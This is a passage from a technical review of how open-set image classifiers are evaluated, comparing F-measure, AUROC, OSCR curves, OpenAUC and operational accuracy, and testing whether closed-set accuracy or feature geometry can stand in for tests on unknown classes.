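*OpenAUC* (2022) identifies another fault, which is that the F-measure can stay the same when a classifier accepts more unknown inputs. At 0.65, the classifier accepts the known input that it mislabels and rejects four unknown ones. If it instead rejected that known input and accepted one of those four unknowns, it would still give three correct labels among five acceptances. The F-measure would stay at 0.60, but the FAR would double to 0.4. The paper concludes that if a classifier has at least as many false positives for known classes as correct rejections, another classifier can match its F-measure while accepting every unknown input.

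That condition is too loose, because the exchange works only with known inputs that the classifier has accepted under a wrong label. Suppose a classifier labels five known inputs correctly and accepts three of five unknown inputs. It meets the condition, and its F-measure is 10/13, or 0.77. A classifier that accepts all five unknown inputs can score at most 10/15, or 0.67. The fault is therefore serious only when a classifier often confuses its known classes.

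The paper's experiments support the more general worry about lenient thresholds. On standard image collections, the F-measure and two related measures fell rapidly as the classifier rejected more unknown inputs. One of the related measures, normalised accuracy, is a weighted average of accuracy on known and unknown inputs. On CIFAR+10 and TinyImageNet, it peaked at thresholds that rejected very few unknown images.

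### AUROC and the FAR at 95% acceptance

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one known and one unknown input in which the known input has the higher score. The example has 25 such pairs. The known inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 each score above all five unknowns, those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score above four, and the one at 0.40 scores above two. The AUROC is therefore 20/25, or 0.80.

This number needs no threshold and does not depend on the mix of known and unknown inputs. However, it does not reflect whether known inputs are classified correctly. The known input at 0.80 contributes four of the 20 pairs, even though the classifier puts it in the wrong class.

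AUROC also averages over thresholds that a designer might never use. A second classifier could have the same labels and scores for the known inputs, but score one unknown at 0.99 and the other four below 0.40. Its AUROC would also be 0.80, because each known input scores above four of the five unknowns. If no false acceptances are allowed, the first classifier accepts 40% of the known inputs and the second accepts none. At a FAR of 0.2, the first accepts 80% and the second accepts all of them.

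Many papers also report the FAR at 95% known acceptance, often written FPR95. It corresponds to a threshold that somebody could use, but it depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known inputs. With five known inputs, reaching 95% requires accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.40 and the FAR is 0.6. Accepting only four allows a threshold of 0.70 and a FAR of 0.2, so a single poorly scored input triples the FAR. Mislabelled inputs count as accepted here too.

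FPR@95% values are not always comparable across papers. In their plankton study, Chen and colleagues treat the unknown class as positive, so their "FPR@95%" is the share of *known* images that the classifier rejects at a threshold meant to reject 95% of unknown ones. Both versions happen to be 0.6 in the ten-input example, but theirs measures false rejection and the other measures false acceptance.

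### The OSCR curve

Dhamija and colleagues wanted a measure that included both the labels and the rejections. Their open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots two shares against each other as the threshold $\theta$ moves:

$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta)=\frac{\text{known inputs with the correct label and a score above }\theta}{\text{all known inputs}},$$

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\theta)=\frac{\text{unknown inputs with a score of at least }\theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}.$$

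The table's third column gives the correct classification rate (CCR). At a threshold of 0.55, the curve passes through a FAR of 0.4 and a CCR of 0.6. At the right-hand end of the curve, the classifier accepts every input, and the CCR equals closed-set accuracy, which is 0.8 here. The FAR is a share of the unknown inputs and the CCR is a share of the known ones, so adding more unknown inputs of the same kind does not move the curve.

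They were partly motivated by dissatisfaction with plots of accuracy against confidence, which earlier work had used to compare methods. Squaring every score changes such a plot, even though the inputs stay in the same order and a matching threshold gives the same decisions. Squaring the scores does not change the OSCR curve. They also criticise the area under the precision–recall curve. In a contest to predict clicks on advertisements, the algorithm with the largest area was the best at almost no level of recall.

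Their results depend heavily on the point at which one reads the curve. The table gives the CCR for networks trained on MNIST digits, with 10,032 Devanagari characters as the unknown inputs. Two of the networks were also trained on letters, either as an extra "background" class or with the entropic open-set loss, which evens out the network's outputs on negative examples.

| Training | FAR 0.01% | FAR 0.1% | FAR 1% | FAR 10% |
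|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 0% | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| Letters as a background class | 0% | 44.0% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| Letters with the entropic loss | 71.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

The entropic loss is 8 points ahead of training on digits alone at a FAR of 10%, and 88 points ahead at 1%. The leftmost column, for a FAR of 0.01%, is fragile because 0.01% of 10,032 characters is a single image. Dhamija and colleagues leave that column blank for another test, which has 4,500 unknown images.

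The curves of two methods can also cross, so which method is better depends on how many false acceptances are tolerable. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and part of CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, the entropic loss was ahead of the background class at a FAR of 0.1% (17.8% to 16.0%) but behind at 10% (58.6% to 60.5%).

The curve for all classes together can hide a low CCR for one known class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, use one threshold for the whole classifier but calculate the CCR separately for each known class. They found that these rates diverged widely as the threshold rose to reject more unknown inputs. A biologist who relied on the overall rate might not notice that the classifier had stopped accepting one of the species.

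### OpenAUC and the area under the curve

Many papers reduce the OSCR curve to the area under it. In the example, the four correctly labelled known inputs score above five, five, four and two unknowns respectively. That is 16 of the 25 pairs of a known and an unknown input, so the area is 0.64.

*OpenAUC* turns this count into a definition. With $s$ for the acceptance score, $h$ for the classifier's label and $y$ for the true one, a known input $x_K$ and an unknown input $x_U$ drawn at random give

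$$\mathrm{OpenAUC}=\Pr\big[h(x_K)=y\ \text{ and }\ s(x_K)>s(x_U)\big].$$

When the acceptance score is the probability of the chosen class, as in the original OSCR curve, OpenAUC is the area under that curve. The paper's definition also allows the acceptance score to come from a different model than the label, for example a distance to the training data. The paper replaces a numerical integral with a count of pairs, which gives the exact area and leads to a loss function for training. Approximations of the integral can be noticeably inaccurate in small tests. For example, joining the five points in the first table with straight lines would give an area of 0.68 instead of 0.64.

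The usual alternative is to report closed-set accuracy and AUROC separately, or to multiply them. In the example, the product happens to equal OpenAUC, at 0.64. If the mislabelled input were the one at 0.40, OpenAUC would be 0.72, and if it were the one at 0.95, OpenAUC would be 0.60. Accuracy and AUROC are both 0.8 in all three cases. OpenAUC is highest when the mislabelled known inputs are the ones a threshold would reject first.

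OpenAUC can never exceed closed-set accuracy on the same inputs, because a pair counts only if the label is correct. Readers can use this limit to check published tables. *Towards Effective Open-set Graph Class-incremental Learning* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-set accuracy next to the area under the curve, which it calls "OSCR" and describes as threshold-agnostic. For one of the methods tested, the area on one dataset is 0.370 and the accuracy is 0.364. This is impossible under the usual definitions, so the two numbers must come from different inputs or different rules.

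A high OpenAUC limits the FAR, though not tightly. If the classifier rejects a share $a$ of known inputs at some threshold, then every pair of a rejected known input and an accepted unknown one is in the wrong order. The share of such pairs is $a\times\mathrm{FAR}$, so

$$\mathrm{FAR}\le\frac{1-\mathrm{OpenAUC}}{a}.$$

*OpenAUC* proves an equivalent result. With an OpenAUC of 0.99 and a false rejection rate of 5%, the result guarantees only that the FAR is at most 20%. Guaranteeing a FAR of at most 1% would require an OpenAUC of 0.9995, and even that guarantee would apply only to unknown inputs like those in the test.

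The second classifier described above, with one unknown at 0.99, has the same OpenAUC as the first (0.64), although the two behave very differently at low FARs. The paper acknowledges this weakness, noting that only the part of the curve with few false acceptances matters for self-driving cars, and suggests averaging over that part alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues also report the area, but warn that it shares many of AUROC's problems because it combines all thresholds, while a system in use has only one.

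### Setting the threshold

Reading the CCR at a FAR of 1% from an OSCR curve means choosing the threshold using the unknown inputs in the test. The result describes what the classifier could do if the designer already knew the right threshold. Before deployment, the designer has to find the threshold with other data.

In *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026) identify people by their vein patterns. They set the threshold using validation images of enrolled people and of "pseudo-unknowns", people from the known group whom they had not enrolled. They propose trying many thresholds and keeping the one that maximises OSCR or AUROC. But neither AUROC nor the area under the OSCR curve changes with the threshold, so neither can be used to choose one. Their alternative, setting a maximum FAR on the pseudo-unknowns, does yield a threshold.

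The simplest method uses only known inputs. The designer sets the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the labelled examples held out of training. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of that acceptance rate is 0.7 percentage points, so the rate should be about the same for new inputs from the same classes. But this method does not determine the FAR, which varied widely with the kind of unknown input in Hein and colleagues' tests on MNIST.

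A designer with validation unknowns can choose a threshold to reach a particular FAR, but that FAR applies only to those unknowns. Suppose they score 0.52, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.55 rejects them all, so the validation FAR is zero. On the five unknown inputs of the running example, the same threshold gives a FAR of 0.4. A larger validation set drawn from the same classes would make the estimate of zero more precise, but no closer to 0.4.

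If the validation unknowns resemble the known classes more than the real unknowns do, the threshold will instead be too strict, and the classifier will needlessly reject known inputs. Recording the FAR separately for each validation class, as in the test, at least shows when the average is an unreliable forecast.

### Threshold rules for counting plankton

Biologists use plankton classifiers to estimate how common each group of organisms is, so Chen and colleagues compared threshold rules by the error in those estimates. They drew images into simulated communities of 500 and calculated the distortion, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, with "unknown" counted as one of the groups. If a sample is 50% species A, 30% species B and 20% unknown, and the classifier reports 40%, 30% and 30%, the distortion is 0.10.

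They used the softmax confidence as the score and set every threshold on validation images. Distortion in the test communities was:

| Rule for the threshold | Zooplankton | Phytoplankton | ZooLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Highest F-measure for detecting unknown images | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
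| Lowest distortion in validation communities | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

(The phytoplankton and ZooLake entries in the last row are averages over five simulations, and the rest come from one.)

The F-measure in the second row treats unknown images as the ones to find. For zooplankton, it led to a threshold that accepted only 43% of known test images. The rule in the last row accepted 92%, and its distortion was close to 0.117, the value for the best possible threshold. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of known images needs no unknown images and did almost as well. On ZooLake the difference was negligible.

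The rules also lead to errors in different directions. With 95% of known images accepted, the zooplankton classifier mostly overcounted known organisms because it accepted unknown ones as known. With the F-measure rule, nearly all the distortion came from rejecting known organisms. A badly chosen threshold can therefore make a population appear to collapse or bloom when it has not.

The third row shows a threshold that did not carry over from validation to test. For zooplankton, the whole distortion of 0.695 came from known organisms that the classifier missed, so it must have rejected at least 70% of known images on average. Yet the paper reports that rejecting 95% of the unknown test images would mean rejecting 31% of the known ones. The threshold chosen with the validation unknowns was apparently much stricter than the test unknowns required.

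The most successful rule has the same weakness, because it needs validation communities that resemble the real ones. In zooplankton communities dominated by one species, with 40% unknown images, its distortion was 0.119, compared with 0.151 for the best of the other rules. But when the unknown images were mainly bubbles and fibres, also at 40%, another rule had lower distortion, at 0.032 compared with 0.043. The validation communities with unknown images had contained none of that debris. When Chen and colleagues sampled images at their natural frequencies, unknown images made up 10% of the validation communities and 71% of the test communities, mostly from a single held-out organism. The threshold chosen in validation then worked poorly on the test communities.

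The best rule also depends on what the biologist wants to know. For naming the three most common groups, the F-measure threshold was slightly better than the 95% rule (an average overlap of 0.74 versus 0.72), despite its much larger errors in abundance. Choosing the score by AUROC would have led to greater distortion on ZooLake. Softmax confidence had the highest AUROC of the scores tested but a distortion of 0.120, compared with 0.091 for a score based on distance from the class averages.

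### Operational open-set accuracy

In 2024, Steve Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy, a measure that includes the choice of threshold in the test. The designer fixes a threshold on validation data, then measures accuracy at that threshold on separate test data. *COSTARR* (2025), which adopts it as its main measure, repeats the argument that an engineer deploying an open-set system must choose a threshold and needs to know beforehand how accurate the system will be, and that AUROC and the OSCR curve do not measure this.

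In the running example, if validation leads to a threshold of 0.55, the operational accuracy is 0.6, whereas a threshold of 0.65 would have given 0.7. AUROC and OpenAUC are the same at both thresholds, so neither reflects the tenth of the inputs that received a wrong response because the threshold was poorly chosen.

Bahavan and colleagues compare training methods by AUROC, OSCR and closed-set accuracy. They object that operational accuracy needs a validation set and that it decouples the threshold from the boundary between the known classes and similar unknown ones. If the validation unknowns come from a different collection, a training method could score badly because of those images rather than its features.

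This is a good reason not to rank training methods by operational accuracy alone, but a weaker reason to avoid the measure when judging a complete system. Every system in use needs a threshold, and a poor source of validation unknowns will harm its performance in use as well as in evaluation. AUROC does not measure that harm. *COSTARR* reports the OSCR curve and AUROC alongside operational accuracy, so readers can distinguish a poor score from a poor threshold.

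Operational accuracy has the same faults as accuracy. If the test contains nine known inputs for every unknown one, a FAR of 100% lowers it by only 10 percentage points. A paper that uses the measure should also give the correct classification rate and the FAR at the chosen threshold, so that readers can calculate the accuracy for their own mix of known and unknown inputs. Repeating the test with thresholds from an easy and a hard validation set would show how far Bahavan and colleagues' objection applies.

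### When unknown inputs far outnumber known ones

A FAR that looks small can still mean that most accepted inputs are unknown. Suppose a system receives 1,000 known inputs and 100,000 unknown ones, accepts 90% of the known inputs and has a FAR of 1%. It accepts 900 known inputs and 1,000 unknown ones, so 53% of what it accepts is unknown. With only 1,000 unknown inputs, the same classifier and threshold would let in 10 of them, about 1% of the total. In general, if $q_K$ is the share of known inputs accepted, the unknown share among accepted inputs is

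$$\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{FAR}}{\alpha\,\mathrm{FAR}+(1-\alpha)\,q_K}.$$

AUROC, OpenAUC and the OSCR curve are the same for both mixes. Accuracy changes but is unhelpful. With 100,000 unknown inputs, the system is 98.9% accurate even if all 900 accepted known inputs are labelled correctly, while a system that rejected everything would be 99.0% accurate. The F-measure, at 0.62, does reflect the false acceptances.

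A designer can therefore use the expected mix of known and unknown inputs to decide which part of the OSCR curve to read. To keep the unknown share of accepted inputs at 10% while accepting 90% of the known ones, this system would need a FAR of 0.1%. Estimating the mix in use requires unlabelled data or a hand-labelled sample, but even a rough estimate helps, because the required FAR can differ by a factor of a hundred between uses.

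Such a requirement changes the comparison between Dhamija and colleagues' digit networks. Suppose 1,000 digits are mixed with 100,000 Devanagari characters. At a FAR of 1%, the network with the entropic loss labels 958 digits correctly and accepts 1,000 characters. At 0.1%, it labels 875 digits correctly and accepts 100 characters, so about a tenth of the accepted inputs are unknown. The network trained on digits alone is only 8 points behind at a FAR of 10%, but at 0.1% it labels no digits.

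Low FARs are also hard to measure. At a true FAR of 0.1%, a test with 10,000 unknown images would produce about 10 false acceptances, with a standard error of about 3 even if the images were independent. Scaling this to 100,000 unknown inputs in use gives a forecast of about 100 false acceptances with a standard error of about 30, without accounting for any new classes among those inputs.

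## Using closed-set accuracy or feature geometry as a stand-in

Held-out classes use up labelled data, and measuring a very low FAR takes tens of thousands of unknown images. Judging a classifier from its known classes alone would avoid both problems. Researchers have proposed two stand-ins for a test on unknowns. One is accuracy on the known classes. The other is the geometry of the features, meaning how tightly each class clusters, how far apart the clusters lie and how long the feature vectors are.

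### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown inputs. One might expect the reverse, because a very accurate classifier could have fitted its features too closely to the known classes. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet, using ordinary training and two versions of ARPL, a method that learns points in feature space to represent "not this class". The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for separating known from unknown inputs was 0.95.

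That figure mixes easy and hard datasets. Networks label digits more accurately than TinyImageNet photographs and also find unknown digits easier to reject, so a correlation could appear even if accuracy made no difference within a dataset. Vaze and colleagues' other tests avoid this problem. Among networks of several designs with the same 1,000 known ImageNet classes, the correlation was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones. Among the ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

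They also improved the training of a single small network on TinyImageNet step by step and found a correlation of 0.93. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100% and divides the rest among the other classes.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, softmax confidence | 64.3% | 68.9% |
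| The same network, largest raw score | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

AUROC rose at every step, but the gain per point of accuracy varied widely. It was 0.4 points between 100 and 200 epochs and 2.8 points with warm-up and label smoothing. The size of the accuracy gain was therefore not enough to predict the size of the AUROC gain.

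A new method's lead over a poorly trained baseline is weak evidence that its open-set component works. Earlier papers compared their methods with a plain classifier that scored 57.7% on TinyImageNet but had been trained for only 30 epochs. With better training and the largest raw score as its open-set score, the plain classifier gained an average of 15.6 points across six benchmarks and came within 0.03 points of the stronger version of ARPL trained with the same improvements.

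### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. With unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated classifier minimizes the usual training loss. They therefore expect classifiers with lower test error to be better calibrated, and low confidence to be a better sign of a new class. But a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on known inputs and still overconfident on unknown ones, as in world B.

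Part of the improvement may come from higher scores on known inputs. Suppose better training raises the lowest known score in the earlier ten-input example from 0.40 to 0.75 and changes nothing else. The AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88. A designer who wants to accept all five known inputs can now set the threshold at 0.70 instead of 0.40, which cuts the FAR from 0.6 to 0.2. The unknown inputs' scores have not changed, so the FAR at a fixed threshold of 0.55 is still 0.4.

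### Where accuracy fails to predict AUROC

Changing the score can change AUROC without affecting accuracy. *SphOR* tested several scores on one network that labelled 88.9% of known aircraft correctly. For hard unknowns, the AUROC was 81.4% with distances to the nearest training images, 79.9% with the largest raw score and 59.0% with PostMax.

The more accurate network can also be worse at detecting unknowns when both networks use the same scoring rule. *SphOR* compared a plain classifier with supervised contrastive learning, which trains features by pulling images of the same class together and pushing other images away. On birds, with ImageNet pretraining and the largest raw score as the scoring rule, the contrastive network was 7 points less accurate (78.2% versus 85.2%), but its AUROC was 5.4 points higher on easy unknowns and 1.5 points higher on hard ones. In Vaze and colleagues' own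 ImageNet results, the plain classifier was 0.6 points more accurate than ARPL but 1.2 points worse on hard unknowns.

The strength of the correlation depends on which models are compared. *SphOR* gives bird results for six training methods, from which the correlation can be calculated. When the networks started from random weights, accuracy ranged from 47% to 83%, and its correlation with AUROC was 0.98 for easy unknowns and 0.99 for hard ones. With ImageNet pretraining, accuracy ranged only from 78% to 91%, and the correlations were 0.34 and 0.73. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is plausible because accuracy separates poor classifiers from good ones more reliably than it ranks the good ones. A designer is usually choosing among good ones. Vaze and colleagues also noticed that their trend was less clear at very high accuracy.

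### From a correlation to a false acceptance rate

Even a strong correlation between accuracy and AUROC is not enough to calculate a particular model's FAR. Predicting AUROC from accuracy requires fitting a line to models already tested on unknown inputs, and the line differs between easy and hard unknowns. Individual models also deviate from the line. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 5 points across models, the standard deviation around the line is 2.4 points at a correlation of 0.88 and 3.9 points at a correlation of 0.63.

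The step from AUROC to FAR adds more uncertainty. Suppose the scores of known and unknown inputs both follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 83%, and the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. The FAR then depends on how widely the unknown scores spread:

| Standard deviation of unknown scores | FAR |
|---|---|
| Twice that of known scores | 40% |
| Equal to that of known scores | 62% |
| Half that of known scores | 88% |

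The highest AUROC for a single network in the TinyImageNet table was 83%. That network's accuracy of 84.2% does not indicate which of these three FARs is closest to its own.

### Familiar features

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which is that deep networks detect unknown inputs by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. Training favors features that help a network tell the known classes apart. A network trained on birds may learn to respond to hooked bills and yellow breasts, but if no training species has a blue wing patch, nothing in training pushes it to learn a response to one. An unknown bird with a hooked bill, a yellow breast and a blue wing patch then produces the familiar responses, and the patch does not lower its score.

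Xia, Dong and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021). They treat a network's learned filters as templates for parts of the known classes. An image that matches few templates produces weak responses, which place it near the centre of feature space. They trained networks on MNIST in three ways and compared the last convolutional layer's responses to a 2, an 8 and a picture of a cat. The cat produced the weakest responses each time, but comparing three images is only a weak test of the idea.

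The hypothesis predicts that a digit classifier will easily reject a smudge or a cat, but will have difficulty rejecting a 9 that looks like a 4. It also predicts that a classifier will wrongly reject a known object when something hides the object's familiar parts. *SphOR* uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a model mistakes a new class for a similar known one, often with high confidence.

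The Semantic Shift Benchmark allows a partial test because it groups unknown birds by the visual attributes they share with known species. Bahavan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each unknown image's features and those of the most similar known test image, then averaged the results for four training methods on birds, cars and aircraft. The averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 for easy unknowns and from 0.86 to 0.93 for hard ones, and hard unknowns had the higher average in all 12 combinations of method and dataset.

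This agrees with the hypothesis but does not rule out that the network detects novel features, because hard unknowns probably have both more familiar features and fewer novel ones. A better test would add a new marking to pictures of a known bird without covering anything the network relies on. If the hypothesis is right, the score should hardly fall.

### Feature length

If unknown inputs produce weak responses, their feature vectors should be short. Vaze and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. In a last layer without constant terms, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every raw score. Suppose there are two classes. If the correct class's score is higher by 2, doubling the length reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If the wrong class's score is higher by 2, doubling the length raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Training therefore lengthens the features of images that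 the network classifies correctly and discourages long features for doubtful ones.

Vaze and colleagues expect the network to respond to an image from a new class much as it does to a known-class image it is unsure about. When they trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known and unknown images were similar in length at first, but those of known images grew much more during training. Length alone worked well as a score for deciding which images to accept as known. They prefer the largest logit to softmax confidence because softmax discards much of the information about length.

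Later results suggest that feature length is an unreliable way to rank training methods. The table gives accuracy and two AUROCs on hard unknowns for Bahavan and colleagues' networks, one using feature length as the score and the other using softmax confidence. ConOSR and SpHOR train partly on Mixup images, which blend two images and their labels. SpHOR-Lite is SpHOR without Mixup.

| Training method | Birds: accuracy | Birds: length | Birds: confidence | Cars: accuracy | Cars: length | Cars: confidence |
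|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 71.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 90.9% | 75.2% | 78.7% |
| ConOSR | 75.9% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 92.7% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| SpHOR-Lite | 74.2% | 64.8% | 70.1% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| SpHOR | 77.1% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 92.9% | 61.5% | 81.4% |

SpHOR has the worst result by length and the best by confidence in both collections and on aircraft. Ranking the methods by accuracy works much better here. It puts all four in the correct order on birds, and on cars it swaps only two methods, whose AUROCs differ by 0.2 points.

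*SphOR* reports a similar conflict. On aircraft, adding Mixup cut the AUROC of length from 71.1% to 55.8%, close to chance. But averaged over birds, cars and aircraft, Mixup raised the AUROC of the largest raw score from 79.4% to 80.9% for hard unknowns. Label smoothing made length a better signal in all three collections. It lowered the average AUROC of the largest raw score from 79.4% to 79.1% for hard unknowns, but raised it by 3.3 points for easy ones.

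Whether known or unknown inputs have longer features can also vary by model. Bahavan and colleagues note that on large-scale models, unknown inputs tend to have longer features than known ones, so PostMax divides the largest raw score by the feature length. On such a model, a rule that rejects short feature vectors would tend to reject known inputs and accept unknown ones. You cannot tell which inputs have longer features by measuring known images alone.

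GHOST, the method of Rabinowitz and colleagues, avoids assuming a direction. For every known class $k$, it records the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of each feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images. A new input with features $\varphi_d$ gets the class $k$ with the largest raw score $z_k$, and its acceptance score is

$$\gamma=\frac{z_k}{s},\qquad s=\sum_d\frac{|\varphi_d-\mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}}.$$

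Suppose a class has two features with means 10 and 4 and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. An input at $(12,4)$ has $s=1$, and an input at $(12,6)$ has $s=5$. If both have a raw score of 8, their acceptance scores are 8 and 1.6. Unusually long and unusually short features both increase $s$.

In an example from Rabinowitz and colleagues, a network labelled another kind of shark as a hammerhead, although many of the shark's features were much further from the hammerhead averages than a real hammerhead's. The researchers tested GHOST on several networks trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unknown images, and reported statistically significant improvements in AUROC, the area under the OSCR curve and the FAR at 95% known acceptance.

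GHOST leaves the trained network and the labels it predicts unchanged, so closed-set accuracy, cluster tightness and feature length are the same with and without it. If GHOST lowers FAR at the same known acceptance rate, none of these three stand-ins will change.

### Tight and widely spaced clusters

Advocates of compact clusters argue that they leave more of feature space free for unknown inputs. Bahavan and colleagues link this geometry to lower open space risk, but their evidence is based on distances between features, not the volume ratio. *SphOR* describes open space risk as the chance of rejecting known inputs, which is false rejection.

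Clusters can tighten without any change in the FAR. Suppose known 4s lie up to 2 units from their prototype and most unknown 9s lie about 1.5 units from it. If training halves both distances, the threshold needed to accept all the 4s drops from 2 units to 1, and the classifier still accepts the same 9s. If the other prototypes stay where they are, the spacing between prototypes also increases relative to cluster size. Both improvements can be measured on known data, but checking whether the 9s moved closer too requires examples of 9s.

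Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier prototype method that penalises distance from the class prototype. They trained it on MNIST with two features so they could plot the result. It gave compact clusters, but three of them still overlapped with unknown images near the centre of the plane. They therefore add a penalty on the variance of the prototypes' distances from their common centre. This penalty is 16.7 when five prototypes lie on a circle of radius 10 and a sixth is in the middle, and zero when all six lie on the circle. It thus discourages a known class from occupying the centre, where Xia and colleagues expect unknown inputs to land.

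On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from the earlier method's 82.8% to 86.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 92.9% to 94.6%, so the gain in AUROC may not come from the position of the clusters alone. Vaze and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 93.6% on the same benchmark with a plain classifier that had no constraint on prototypes but was trained for much longer.

*SphOR* measured spacing as the average angle between class means. A penalty that pushes the classes towards right angles increased it on all four datasets tested:

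| Dataset | Average angle | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.2° to 81.2° | 86.9% to 87.5% | 75.2% to 77.5% |
| Cars | 81.2° to 82.4° | 92.8% to 93.0% | 80.8% to 81.0% |
| Aircraft | 78.1° to 80.3° | 89.7% to 89.7% | 82.6% to 81.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 74.3° to 83.3° | 83.8% to 84.1% (not divided by difficulty) | – |

The largest increase in spacing, 9 degrees on TinyImageNet, came with a gain of only 0.3 points. On aircraft, spacing also increased, but the result for hard unknowns got worse. These networks had no ImageNet pretraining. With pretraining, the same penalty lowered AUROC for hard unknowns on birds, cars and aircraft by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

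Bahavan and colleagues' own method, SmoothOP, changes the amount of label smoothing for each training image. Let $u_i$ be the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the right one. The smoothing for image $i$ is

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+e^{|\alpha|u_i}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the usual amount and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\alpha=2$, an image that the network labels correctly by a margin of 0.85 gets a smoothing of 0.51, and one that it gets wrong by 0.5 gets 0.16. Less smoothing pulls an image harder towards its own class, so SmoothOP concentrates the pull on images that the network finds difficult.

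Adding SmoothOP to four training methods on birds, cars and aircraft made clusters tighter in 11 of the 12 combinations and moved them further apart in all 12. With softmax confidence as the score, AUROC for hard unknowns rose in eight combinations and fell in four. The changes ranged from $-0.2$ to $+1.8$ points, and even the largest was close to the standard deviation between training runs. For SpHOR on aircraft, clusters became tighter and moved further apart, but AUROC fell by 0.1 points.

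Bahavan and colleagues see support for the geometric account in ConOSR on birds, the one combination where clusters did not tighten, because its results on easy unknowns also got worse. But its AUROC for hard unknowns, the ones most likely to cause false acceptances, rose with all four scores they tested, which counts against the account.

It is unclear whether any of this lowered the FAR on hard unknowns. The main comparisons in both papers use AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve. Bahavan and colleagues also plot the OSCR curves and describe a consistent upward shift for hard unknowns. A higher curve means more correct labels at the same FAR, but some of that gain can come from better classification of known images. Separating this from better rejection of unknowns would require the FAR at a fixed acceptance rate for known images.

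### Checking a stand-in against held-out classes

A designer can test a stand-in by training several models, ranking them by it, and comparing that ranking with their FARs on held-out classes of rising similarity to the known ones. Each model needs its own threshold, set to accept the same share of validation images from the known classes. The following invented results are for five bird classifiers that each accept 95% of known images:

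| Model | Accuracy | FAR, easy | FAR, medium | FAR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 38% | 62% |
| B | 88% | 24% | 35% | 66% |
| C | 86% | 27% | 44% | 58% |
| D | 83% | 33% | 47% | 60% |
| E | 79% | 40% | 55% | 64% |

Among the ten pairs formed by five models, the more accurate model has the lower FAR in all ten on easy unknowns, nine on medium ones, and five on hard ones. Random ranking would also get five right on average. An average over the three groups would still favour A and would hide that accuracy stops being useful on hard unknowns.

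The designer can repeat the comparison with cluster tightness and spacing, measured on held-out images from the known classes. Dividing the average distance within classes by the average distance between class means prevents a model from looking better just because its features have a smaller scale. The designer should test all the models on the same held-out classes, and no model's pretraining data should include those classes.

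Small differences in FAR may be due to chance. The benchmark has 991 images of hard unknown birds, so a FAR of 60% has a standard error of 1.6 points if the images are independent. Comparing two models on the same images is often more precise than comparing them on different images. The four-point difference between the FARs of A and C has a standard error of 1.0 point if the models disagree on 10% of the images, and 2.0 points if they disagree on 40%. Retraining each model with several random seeds and repeating the test with other held-out species would show whether the models' ranking is stable.

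Where the rankings differ, the choice should depend on which unknown inputs are expected. If the unlisted birds at a site are close relatives of the known species, C is better, even though it is four points less accurate than A. If the camera mostly photographs squirrels and empty branches, A is probably better, and images of both should be added to the test.
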